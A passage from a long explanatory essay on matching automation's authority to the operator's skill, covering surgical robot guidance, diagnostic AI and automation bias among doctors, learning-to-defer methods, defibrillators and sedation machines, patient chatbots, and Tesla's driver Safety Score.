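Willingness to intervene is also different from skill. An expert who rightly trusts the machine may hardly ever touch the controls, while a nervous beginner may grab them constantly. In the formula, skill belongs in Δ, the advantage of human control, which could well be negative for a beginner. A machine that used only p could give way most readily to an overconfident novice.

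### How sure should the machine be?

The rule for weighing overestimates of skill against underestimates has the same form. Let p now be the probability that the operator is skilled, H the harm from trusting a novice and D the cost of restricting an expert. Full authority is worth granting when its expected cost, (1 − p)H, is less than the expected cost of withholding it, pD, which means

p > H / (H + D).

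If trusting a novice does 20 times as much harm as restricting an expert (H = 20 and D = 1), the threshold for granting authority is p = 20/21, or about 0.95. At p = 0.9, the expected harm is 2 from granting authority and 0.9 from withholding it, so the machine should restrict the operator even though the operator is probably an expert.

H and D depend on what the operator is doing. H may be very high near a large blood vessel but only twice D in a step that is easy to undo, which lowers the threshold to 0.67. The same person could then reasonably have full control in one step and not in the next. Programs that "learn to defer", passing some medical cases to a doctor, are based on a similar trade-off.

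The Milan formula has no place for H and D. It removes 70% of the guiding force at p = 0.7, however dangerous the task is. A small extension shows when that is right. Let g be the share of full help that the machine gives. Suppose that a novice suffers harm of H(1 − g)² from missing help, and that unwanted help costs an expert Dg². Small departures from the ideal then do little damage and large ones do a lot. The expected cost is lowest when

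g = (1 − p)H / ((1 − p)H + pD).

If H and D are equal, this reduces to g = 1 − p, the Milan rule. That may be fair on a block of silicone, where neither mistake hurts anyone. With H = 20 and D = 1, an operator with p = 0.7 should get about 90% of full help, or 2.7 N instead of the Milan rule's 0.9 N. The squared costs are an assumption, but under most plausible assumptions a machine used on patients should withdraw its help later than the Milan machine did.

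Any such rule needs a calibrated probability. The Milan classifiers were trained on equal numbers of novice and skilled runs, so their scores would need correcting for the base rate in a hospital where most operators are skilled. Someone also has to choose H and D. In surgery, the patient bears most of H and the surgeon much of D, so it would be odd to let the surgeon alone choose them.

### Help can slow learning

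So far the calculation treats skill as fixed. But people learn by doing, and help may change how much they learn. According to the guidance hypothesis, physical guidance improves performance while it is present but makes learners depend on it, so they do worse once it is removed.

*Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification in a Virtual Surgical Robotic Training* (2023) tested this with 40 people who had each used a da Vinci robot for less than an hour in total. Half were healthcare trainees and half were engineering students. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups for a task on a virtual surgical robot. One group trained with forces that pushed the hand towards the correct path, another with forces that pushed it away and so exaggerated errors, and the third with no added force. The participants did 15 training trials on the first day and 20 on each of the next three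 days.

The guided group performed best during training, but it had the worst combined score for error and time at the end, when all 38 people who completed the study worked without added forces. People who started out weaker gained more from guidance than those who started out stronger. That fits the idea of giving novices more help, but a machine that guided them for too long might prevent them from becoming skilled.

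A smaller experiment from the Milan laboratory suggests the opposite. Rota, Fan and De Momi (2025), in *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics*, trained eight novices on simple virtual exercises for four days, half of them with guiding forces. After two days' rest, all eight did four more realistic surgical tasks without help. The group that had trained with help had a median score 8% to 22% higher than the other group's on three tasks and 3% lower on the fourth.

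With four people in each group, one talented person could produce such a difference. The score also included the forces that the guidance would have applied, so it partly depended on whether people moved as they had learned to with the guidance. The larger experiment deserves more weight, although guidance may help people more with new tasks than with the one they practised.

Withdrawing help gradually is a possible compromise. In a racing simulator, *Cyber Racing Coach* compared constant steering help, help that faded as the learner improved, and practice alone. Drivers who trained with constant help ended up no better than those who practised alone. Drivers whose help faded retained more skill in the short term and reached a similar level more consistently. However, adaptive help does not always improve learning. In another Milan experiment from 2018, which the force-field study summarises,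 trainees with adaptive help became faster than unassisted trainees but otherwise performed about the same.

A machine can also withdraw help from one part of the task at a time. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues had 50 people with no experience of track driving try a simulated racetrack. Their program compared each person's driving with and without strong help to find the skill that improved most with help. It then supplied 80% of the input on two of the three controls (steering, throttle and brake) and left the third entirely to the learner. After five minutes of this practice, learners' unaided lap times were on average 29 seconds shorter than at the start, compared with 11 seconds for people who had practised alone. The assisted learners also drove more smoothly. The researchers did not measure how long the gains lasted.

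The program looked for the skill a learner was ready to acquire, which was not always the weakest one. A professional coach who watched videos of the drivers thought that most should master the throttle before they practised braking. When the program had data from people driving with strong help, its choice of what to practise matched the coach's more than 90% of the time.

Help raises people's scores, so a program that measures them while helping may remove the help too early, then restore it when their performance falls. The Milan system avoided this loop by measuring everyone in unaided runs first.

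### Adaptive against fixed automation

Few experiments compare help matched to an operator's lasting skill with equally good help that stays the same. Researchers have studied adaptive automation in general more often, but most of these systems respond to workload or events. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found moderate benefits over fixed automation or manual control. Performance improved by about 0.35 standard deviations, safety-related measures by 0.30 and workload by 0.50. The performance gain would put the average person with adaptive automation ahead of about 64% of people without it.

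These figures are rough. Johnson counted a system as adaptive even if the operator changed the level of automation, so the averages mix adaptive with adaptable automation. The paper's reference list is also shorter than the list of studies it pooled, which makes the averages hard to check.

*The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023), an earlier and less positive review, examined 14 studies, mostly on cars and aircraft, and found no consistent evidence that adaptive automation works better across different settings. In normal conditions, adaptive automation tended to produce better overall performance than adaptable automation, but operators tended to trust adaptable automation more and understand the situation better when using it. However, the review also cites a 2022 paper by Calhoun, which concluded from direct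 comparisons that adaptable automation was better for both performance and workload. Most of the research reviewed did not cover breakdowns, when the division of authority matters most.

Johnson's comparison of triggers weakens the case for skill-based automation. Machines that responded to the operator's state brought the largest gains, and those that responded to measured performance, the trigger closest to skill, brought the smallest and least consistent ones. Some operators seem to have felt reprimanded when the automation changed in response to their performance, and worried about losing control whenever they made a mistake. None of the 35 studies measured long-term skill retention, but two tested manual performance after the automated sessions. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation.

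A machine may be able to adapt its help to the situation instead of estimating the operator's skill. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) compared context-dependent help with steering a cursor against manual control, two earlier methods and a level of help set by the user. People in all four skill quarters improved, and the weakest quarter gained 12.3%. Steering a cursor is very different from surgery, but the result suggests that some kinds of help can suit both novices and experts without a skill estimate.

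### When authority changes during a task

Any machine that adjusts its share of control during a task can surprise its operator. *Affective Shared Autonomy*, an experiment with two robot arms, warns that people who don't notice a shift in authority may fight the machine, tensing opposing muscles, until they adapt. In the rope experiment by Güler and colleagues, experienced operators found physical interventions harder to anticipate than novices did. They also felt they had lost authority under the gentler controller, though it did not lower their success rate.

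A more dangerous problem is mode confusion, in which the operator is mistaken about what the machine is doing. Johnson notes that people may fail to take over in an emergency because they expect the automation to deal with it. Adaptive automation makes this mistake easier, since the machine may have handled the same situation an hour earlier, when its estimate of the operator's skill was lower.

Changes in control can be too frequent even when each one is justified. Saghafian and colleagues report that too many adjustments disrupt operators and reduce their performance. A single threshold can cause this problem, because if authority depends on a probability of 0.95 and a live estimate drifts between 0.94 and 0.96, control could change hands every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by granting authority above 0.95 and withdrawing it only below 0.85. However,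 a novice wrongly given control will then keep it for longer.

The machine can also show who has control and why it changed, and let the operator override the change quickly. Johnson recommends both. The Milan system set its forces before each assisted series of runs and kept them fixed during the series. This suits skill, which hardly changes during one operation, but the machine cannot correct a bad estimate until the work is over.

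## Should medical automation treat specialists, trainees and patients differently?

Much medical automation gives advice instead of moving an instrument. A diagnostic program marks a suspicious spot on an image or lists likely diseases, and the doctor decides what to do. Showing this advice to some people and not others makes sense only if some benefit more from it or some are more easily misled by it.

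### Who gains from diagnostic AI

The best-known evidence that beginners gain most from AI comes from skin cancer diagnosis. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) asked 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with AI. When the program showed a probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced people gained the most. Experts gained about 13 percentage points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and nothing when they were confident. Accuracy did not improve when the program instead showed a single probability of cancer or a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

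However, gain correlated only weakly with experience (−0.18), which accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain between people. A clinic that offered the program only to juniors would have withheld it from many seniors who could have benefited.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found no reliable link between radiologists' experience or skill and how much they benefited from AI. They had 140 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without AI, giving a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect ranged from reducing a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit, and unaided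 accuracy was a poor predictor. Errors in the AI's predictions had a much clearer effect on the results.

Yu and colleagues also found that a study that ranks doctors by their unaided scores and measures improvement on the same cases will tend to show the weakest gaining most. A radiologist who misjudges several X-rays through bad luck will probably do better when rereading them with AI, even if the AI is useless, because the bad luck is unlikely to recur. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, a strong but false link between skill and improvement appeared.

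This trap doesn't explain the skin-cancer result, which grouped people by years of experience. The difference more likely arises because Tschandl and colleagues included general practitioners and people with less than a year's experience, while Yu and colleagues studied only radiologists, with a median of six years' experience. Years of experience may distinguish beginners from specialists but not specialists from each other.

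Newer studies mostly find larger gains for beginners. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without a program called PanDerm. It raised accuracy by 17% for those with low competence, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, AI raised the share of cancers detected from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior trainees and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior trainees. The consultants' rise from 68.5% to 70.5% could easily be due to chance. In *Bridging the experience gap* (2026), junior anaesthetists had an average accuracy score of 62 alone and 86 with a language model, compared with 92 for their seniors.

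In the most useful of the new studies, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) in ordinary clinics. For part of the trial, a program marked possible polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) on the live video. The seven less experienced doctors, who had each done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before, found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients without the program and 39.5% with it. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients without the program and 26.7% with it, which is not a significant change.

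Beginners who gain from AI may also raise more false alarms. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), a review of reviews, reports that AI raised the share of cancers that generalists caught from 64.6% to 92.5%, while expert dermatologists improved only from 84.2% to 86.3%. But the generalists also became 6.3% worse at recognising harmless lesions, while the experts did not get worse. A generalist with AI may therefore be well suited to deciding who should see a dermatologist, but less suited to deciding who needs surgery.

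The overall record is mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Six found that AI improved performance more for non-experts, two found more improvement for experts, and nine found similar benefits for both. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical work. Studies also define experience levels differently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026) pooled studies of lung scans and found gains of 17 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. It warned against comparing these figures because "junior" had no standard meaning and only one study covered seniors.

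### When the advice is wrong

A program's mistakes also tend to reduce beginners' accuracy more than experts'. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of the mammograms with correct suggestions and 20% of those with wrong ones. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

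Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a program in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40, and that no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so part of each gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that specialists can safely receive any advice because they will spot the errors.

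Experienced doctors did somewhat better in later experiments. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly marked scans normal without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. With about three readers at each level, one expert unusually unwilling to defer to the AI could have made a large difference.

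Trainees can also classify an image correctly and still follow a misleading risk estimate when deciding on care. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees classified breast images and chose what to do next while seeing misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A test of diagnosis alone would not have detected these changes.

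Whether to show advice to someone depends on both effects. Let a be the share of advice that is correct, G the gain in accuracy from correct advice and L the loss from wrong advice. The advice helps on balance when aG is greater than (1 − a)L, which means

a > L / (G + L).

As an invented example, suppose a trainee's accuracy rises 15 percentage points with correct advice from a program and falls 40 with wrong advice, while a specialist's rises 3 and falls 20. The program must be right at least 73% of the time to help the trainee and 87% of the time to help the specialist. If it is right 80% of the time, it improves the trainee's accuracy by 4 points and reduces the specialist's by 1.6, even though the specialist is harder to mislead. Experts may therefore do better without a program that helps beginners.

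Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts ignore the AI when they are confident. A program could support this by having doctors enter their diagnosis first and showing its advice only on request. Such adaptable automation suits experts better than beginners, since the least experienced people in the skin-cancer study often accepted advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they had been confident.

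Training doctors to use AI does not fully protect them from its mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a little. Doctors may also become less careful when a program marks nothing. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers caught 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked without it, and 39% when they worked with it.

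### Sending each case to the better judge

Clinicians assisted by the program in the PanDerm study were right 80% of the time, and the program alone was right 81% of the time, so on average the clinicians added nothing to its accuracy. An alternative to giving clinicians advice is "learning to defer", in which the program decides some cases alone and passes the others to a person, depending on which has the lower expected error.

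Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the standard method. The program passes on a case when

P(expert is right) ≥ P(program's best answer is right),

where both probabilities are for that particular case. To learn them, the program needs past cases with the true answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible diagnosis, so a program that chooses between seven diseases has eight options. During training, the program tries to minimise

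loss = −log(p_true) − e × log(p_defer),

where p_true is the probability that it gives to the true diagnosis, p_defer is the probability that it gives to deferring, and e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first part rewards correct diagnoses. The second rewards deferring, but only on cases that the expert got right. With enough data and a flexible enough program, choosing the option with the highest probability then gives the same decisions as the rule above.

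Consider a hospital with one program, one specialist and one trainee. Of every 1,000 scans, 600 are routine, 300 are subtle and 100 are unusual, meaning the answer depends on facts about the patient that the program doesn't have. Suppose the error rates are as follows.

| Kind of scan | Number | Program | Specialist | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Subtle | 300 | 15% | 10% | 25% |
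| Unusual | 100 | 40% | 15% | 35% |
| Errors if working alone | | 103 | 69 | 158 |

With the specialist on duty, the program should read the routine scans and pass on the subtle and unusual ones. Together they make 18 + 30 + 15 = 63 errors, fewer than either would make alone. With the trainee on duty, the program should also read the subtle scans and pass on only the unusual ones. Together they make 18 + 45 + 35 = 98 errors. The trainee is worse than the program on average but better on the unusual scans, which are one in ten.

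A deferral system has to account for who is on duty. Suppose the hospital trains the program on the specialist's past readings but leaves the trainee in charge at night. The program then passes the subtle scans to the trainee, and the total rises to 18 + 75 + 35 = 128 errors, 25 more than if the program had worked alone. If the hospital instead trains the program on the trainee's readings and pairs it with the specialist, the total is 78 errors, nine more than the specialist would make alone.

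The method can also account for the expert's time. If using the specialist for one reading counts as being as bad as 0.08 of an error, the program should keep the subtle scans, because the specialist lowers the risk of error on them by only 0.05. The unusual scans should still go to the specialist, who lowers the risk by 0.25.

Tests with real doctors have only just begun. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI. The program, the radiologists alone and the radiologists with AI were all right about 92% of the time. Ordinary learning to defer, in which the system either decides a case itself or passes it to a radiologist, did no better. But when the system could also pass a case to a radiologist along with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and people had to look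 at only 38% of cases.

This is a promising way to show advice only where it helps, but the results don't show that routing by individual skill works, because Sun and colleagues merged the radiologists into one artificial expert. The radiologists had read different sets of images, and training a separate system for each one would have left too little data. The best version used only the name of the disease in question and the program's output, not the images, which suggests that it mainly learned whom to trust about each disease.

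Doctors also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose ability to recognise healthy mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases to the expert when they are doing badly. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, though the experts were simulated. In a clinic, such a system could check the doctor's answers only on the cases it had referred, and often only much later, when a biopsy result came back. If it stopped referring cases because the doctor was tired, it could not detect when the doctor had recovered.

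### Letting non-specialists do specialist work

Some devices do the part of a job that requires a specialist, so almost anyone can do the rest. The clearest success is the automated external defibrillator (AED), often found on airport walls. With a manual defibrillator, a trained person reads the heart's rhythm and decides whether to give a shock and how strong to make it. An AED reads the rhythm itself, gives spoken instructions and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct. Because of this limit, a bystander can use it to save a life with very little risk of doing harm.

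Gundry and colleagues (1999) compared 15 untrained American sixth-graders with 22 ambulance professionals in a simulated cardiac arrest. The children took 90 seconds on average to deliver a shock with an AED, and the professionals took 67. In the Public Access Defibrillation trial (2004), 30 of 128 people survived cardiac arrest in communities where volunteers had AEDs and resuscitation training, compared with 15 of 107 where volunteers had only the training. The volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks.

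The same device may hinder professionals. Chan, Krumholz and colleagues (2010), in *Automated External Defibrillators and Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 11,695 patients in American hospitals. Of those treated with an AED, 16.3% survived, compared with 19.3% of the others. The difference was concentrated in patients whose heart rhythm a shock could not correct, plausibly because staff have to stop chest compressions while an AED analyses the rhythm. Hospitals did not assign AEDs at random, so other differences between the wards may have contributed.

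Many defibrillators for ambulances and hospitals have both an automated and a manual mode, and on some the owner can protect the manual mode with a passcode. These are among the few medical machines that give trained and untrained people different levels of control. That control depends on the user's role rather than a live estimate of their skill, which seems sensible when treatment is urgent.

Guided ultrasound automates a different part of the work: the program gives instructions for moving the probe and detects when the image is good enough. Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021) gave such a program to eight nurses with no experience of heart ultrasound, who scanned 240 patients. Their images were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of patients. Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for lungs, with usable images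 from 98.3% of 176 patients. Specialists still interpreted the images in both studies, so the programs replaced skill in scanning but not in diagnosis.

Screening for diabetic eye disease can leave out the specialist altogether. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program working without specialist review caught 87% of cases of the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The task is narrow, the pictures are always of the same kind, and a positive result leads to a referral rather than treatment.

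Sedation is harder to hand over, because a mistake can stop a patient's breathing within minutes. Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine, sedated patients having a colonoscopy or an examination of the stomach. It gave propofol, a powerful sedative that anaesthetists usually administer in the United States. It monitored oxygen, breathing, blood pressure and heartbeat, and regularly prompted patients to squeeze a handset to check that they were responsive. The machine could reduce or stop the drug on its own, and the clinician could also lighten the sedation. Only the clinician could request more, and the machine blocked the request if the patient had stopped responding.

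In a 1,000-patient trial by Pambianco, Vargo and colleagues (2011), patients on the Sedasys machine had smaller and shorter drops in oxygen than those who received the usual sedatives from the endoscopy team. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the machine in 2010 but approved it in 2013, only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults. The team needed special training, and an anaesthesia professional had to be immediately available.

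Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 because of poor sales, not because of harm to patients. The conditions on its use may have contributed, since a clinic saves less by doing without an anaesthetist at the bedside if it must still keep one nearby. Many endoscopists also preferred deeper sedation than the machine was allowed to give. A device that lets non-specialists do specialist work needs a task that is useful even within tight limits, such as defibrillation.

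### Surgical robots still depend on the surgeon

Surgical robots in clinical use have much less independence than an AED. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (Knudsen, Ghaffar and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale from level 0, where the surgeon does everything, to level 5, where the robot makes every decision. It puts da Vinci-type systems at level 0 because the da Vinci only copies the surgeon's hand movements.

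In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) rated 49 robots on a similar scale that counts such copying as level 1. They placed 86% of the robots at level 1 and 6% at level 3, the highest level any had reached. A level 3 robot can carry out a step by itself, such as cutting bone to a set shape for an artificial joint, once the surgeon has approved the plan.

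Laboratory robots do more on their own. Knudsen and colleagues describe one that stitched two ends of bowel together by itself, and they rate it at level 4 for that task. In 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported a robot that, without human help, clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders from dead pigs.

No surgical robot in routine use appears to adjust its autonomy to an estimate of the surgeon's skill. Surgeons can choose some settings, such as how much the robot scales down their movements. Some orthopaedic robots stop the saw at the edge of the planned cut, but that limit depends on the patient's bone and is the same for experienced surgeons and trainees. Hospitals instead match authority to skill by deciding who may operate and when a supervisor hands over the controls. Experimental systems in Milan and elsewhere adjust their help to the trainee, but they have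 so far had little effect on this practice.

### Patients with a chatbot

Patients have the least medical skill of the three groups, and millions of them now ask chatbots for advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

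When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a chatbot.

Users often left out important symptoms, and the models often offered several possibilities without users being able to pick the right one. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, so a developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed the problem. The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not by themselves solve these communication problems.

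Doctors can have similar trouble. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care. It also cites work that suggests larger benefits when doctors are also trained in AI or when the program is part of a shared procedure.

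An AED measures the heart itself and leaves the user a few simple steps, whereas a chatbot relies on what frightened people think to mention and then leaves them to judge the answer. A chatbot would probably serve patients better if it asked about warning signs in a fixed order, as a nurse on a telephone helpline does, and gave one clear recommendation about where to seek care. A specialist who can weigh several diagnoses would find the same design irritating. The case for treating patients and specialists differently is strong here, although the trial did not test such a design.

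### Does help erode skill?

Even advice that improves doctors' work today might leave them less able to work without it. The current argument began with a study of four Polish clinics, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did unaided in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced a program that marks polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the program arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

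A drop of six percentage points would matter, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the study was not randomised, and Sánchez notes that changes in the patients, the season or other trends over time could explain the result. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the clinics did nearly twice as many colonoscopies after they began using the program. Doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were tired, even if they had lost no skill. The skill also takes years to build, so three months is a short time in which to lose it.

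The Norwegian trial looked for the same loss of skill and found no clear loss. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients at the start and 27.2% after they stopped using the program. In an analysis that allowed for differences between the doctors but not between their patients, the odds of finding one were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 lies below that range, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss that large, but not against a smaller one. However, the two studies counted different kinds of polyp, and neither was randomised.

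The program seems to have helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors only while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to learn from it and keep some of their improvement. Their detection rate was 31.9% before they used the program and 36.3% after it was removed, but most of this apparent gain disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven, all with below-average rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate. With so few examinations from some doctors, the trial could also have missed a modest change in either direction.

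That matters more for trainees than for specialists, who learned to find polyps before the program existed. A trainee who always works with it may reach a specialist's detection rate without developing a specialist's skill, and nobody would notice until the program failed or missed an unusual polyp. Sánchez proposes regularly checking how well doctors perform without AI. No one has yet shown that such checks prevent harm, but they would at least show which doctors could safely take over.

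## Can a car decide who may use its automation?

Drivers who rely on a car's automation have to notice when it fails and take over, much like doctors who rely on a polyp detector. Ordinary driving tests do not cover this. From October 2021 to November 2022, the American carmaker Tesla scored customers' driving to decide who could try its most advanced software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD needs a driver who watches the road and is ready to intervene. Tesla's older, simpler system, Autopilot, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead.

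### How Tesla scored drivers

The original Safety Score combined five measurements from the car's sensors. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* gives the formula, which the company derived from 6 billion miles of driving by its customers. The table applies the formula to an invented driver. Braking at 0.3 g means slowing by 6.7 mph every second.

| Factor | Measure | Invented driver | Effect on predicted collisions |
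|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings (W) | Warnings per 1,000 miles | 10 | × 1.155 |
| Hard braking (B) | Time braking above 0.3 g, as % of time above 0.1 g | 2 | × 1.271 |
| Aggressive turning (T) | Time turning above 0.4 g, as % of time above 0.2 g | 3 | × 1.060 |
| Unsafe following (F) | Time less than 1 second behind another car, as % of time less than 3 seconds behind, at 50 mph or more | 20 | × 1.029 |
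| Forced disengagement (D) | 1 if Autopilot shut off after three ignored warnings, otherwise 0 | 0 | × 1 |

The formula first predicts the number of collisions per million miles:

collisions = 0.682854 × 1.014495^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^D.

It then converts this number into a score:

score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × collisions.

A driver with zero on all five measurements has a predicted rate of 0.68 collisions per million miles and a score of 100. The invented driver has a predicted rate of 1.09, which gives a score of 90.8. Hard braking lowers the score most, and without it the score would be 96.0. Tesla calculated a score for each day and averaged up to 30 days, giving more weight to days with more miles.

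At first, drivers needed a safety score of 100 to get the test version of FSD. *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99* (Nedelea, 2021) reported that on 25 October 2021 Tesla also admitted drivers who scored 99. The difference between the two scores was very small, since an otherwise flawless driver would fall to 99 by braking hard for about half of one per cent of braking time.

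*Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement* (Loveday, 2022) said that by June 2022 owners were reporting access with safety scores of 95, 93 and even 91, although Tesla had not confirmed a new threshold. In November 2022 the company dropped the requirement in North America. Any owner there who had bought the option, then $15,000, could request the software, according to InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta*.

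Loveday notes that the expansion depended on how well the latest software performed. If better software makes a poor supervisor less dangerous, a lower threshold is reasonable. But Tesla also had paying customers waiting, and it published no evidence that drivers who scored 91 supervised FSD as safely as those who scored 100.

### Does a careful driver supervise carefully?

Four of the five factors described how people drove by hand. Only forced disengagement measured how they supervised automation, and it had little effect on the average. A flawless manual driver whose Autopilot shut off because of inattention would score 95.1 that day. If the other 29 days were perfect and equally long, the average would still be 99.8.

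No published study seems to have tested whether the score predicted careful supervision of FSD. Some caution may carry over, since people who keep their distance from other cars may also heed warnings. But supervising differs from driving because it mostly involves watching for rare mistakes rather than acting constantly. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) cites research by Dunn and colleagues, which found that people with experience of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the assistance was on as when they drove themselves. A record of someone's manual driving would not show this increase in distraction.

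Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, told investors in October 2021 that customers using the Safety Score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those who were not. Some may well have started to drive more gently. But they had chosen to join, so they may have been more careful from the start, and those hoping for access to FSD had a strong reason to protect their scores until they got it.

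The formula also rewarded some behaviour unrelated to safety. The original version had no exception for braking at a yellow light, so a driver lost points for stopping hard but not for driving through. Tesla later excluded such braking in cars that could detect the light. The original version also included Autopilot miles when it calculated warnings per 1,000 miles, but ignored warnings that came while Autopilot was steering. The invented driver could therefore halve the warning rate and raise the score from 90.8 to 92.5, without driving any better, by adding 1,000 Autopilot miles to every 1,000 manual ones. Later versions fixed this too. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, so the number of people who exploited either weakness is unknown.

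The 2026 version gives automation a much larger place in the score. According to Tesla's *Safety Score*, version 3.0 counts every mile driven with FSD as 100 and combines those miles with the driver's manual score:

combined score = share of miles with FSD × 100 + share of miles without FSD × manual score.

Someone with a manual score of 60 who uses FSD for 90% of miles therefore gets 96. The score now gives drivers feedback and can affect their insurance price. It might be a fair estimate for an insurer if FSD crashes less often. But it measures the driver less well than the original score did, because people can raise it by driving less themselves.

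The score also barely measures supervision. Suppose the same 90% user drives perfectly by hand but has FSD shut off for inattention every day for a month. The manual score would be 96.6 and the combined score 99.7. Tesla would suspend this driver's access before the month ended, but under a separate rule on repeated shut-offs, not because of the score.

### Locking out inattentive drivers

A lockout takes automation away from a driver who has stopped paying attention. It doesn't require the car to judge the driver's skill or keep a record of past driving. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, compared three systems. Only Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise had a lockout.

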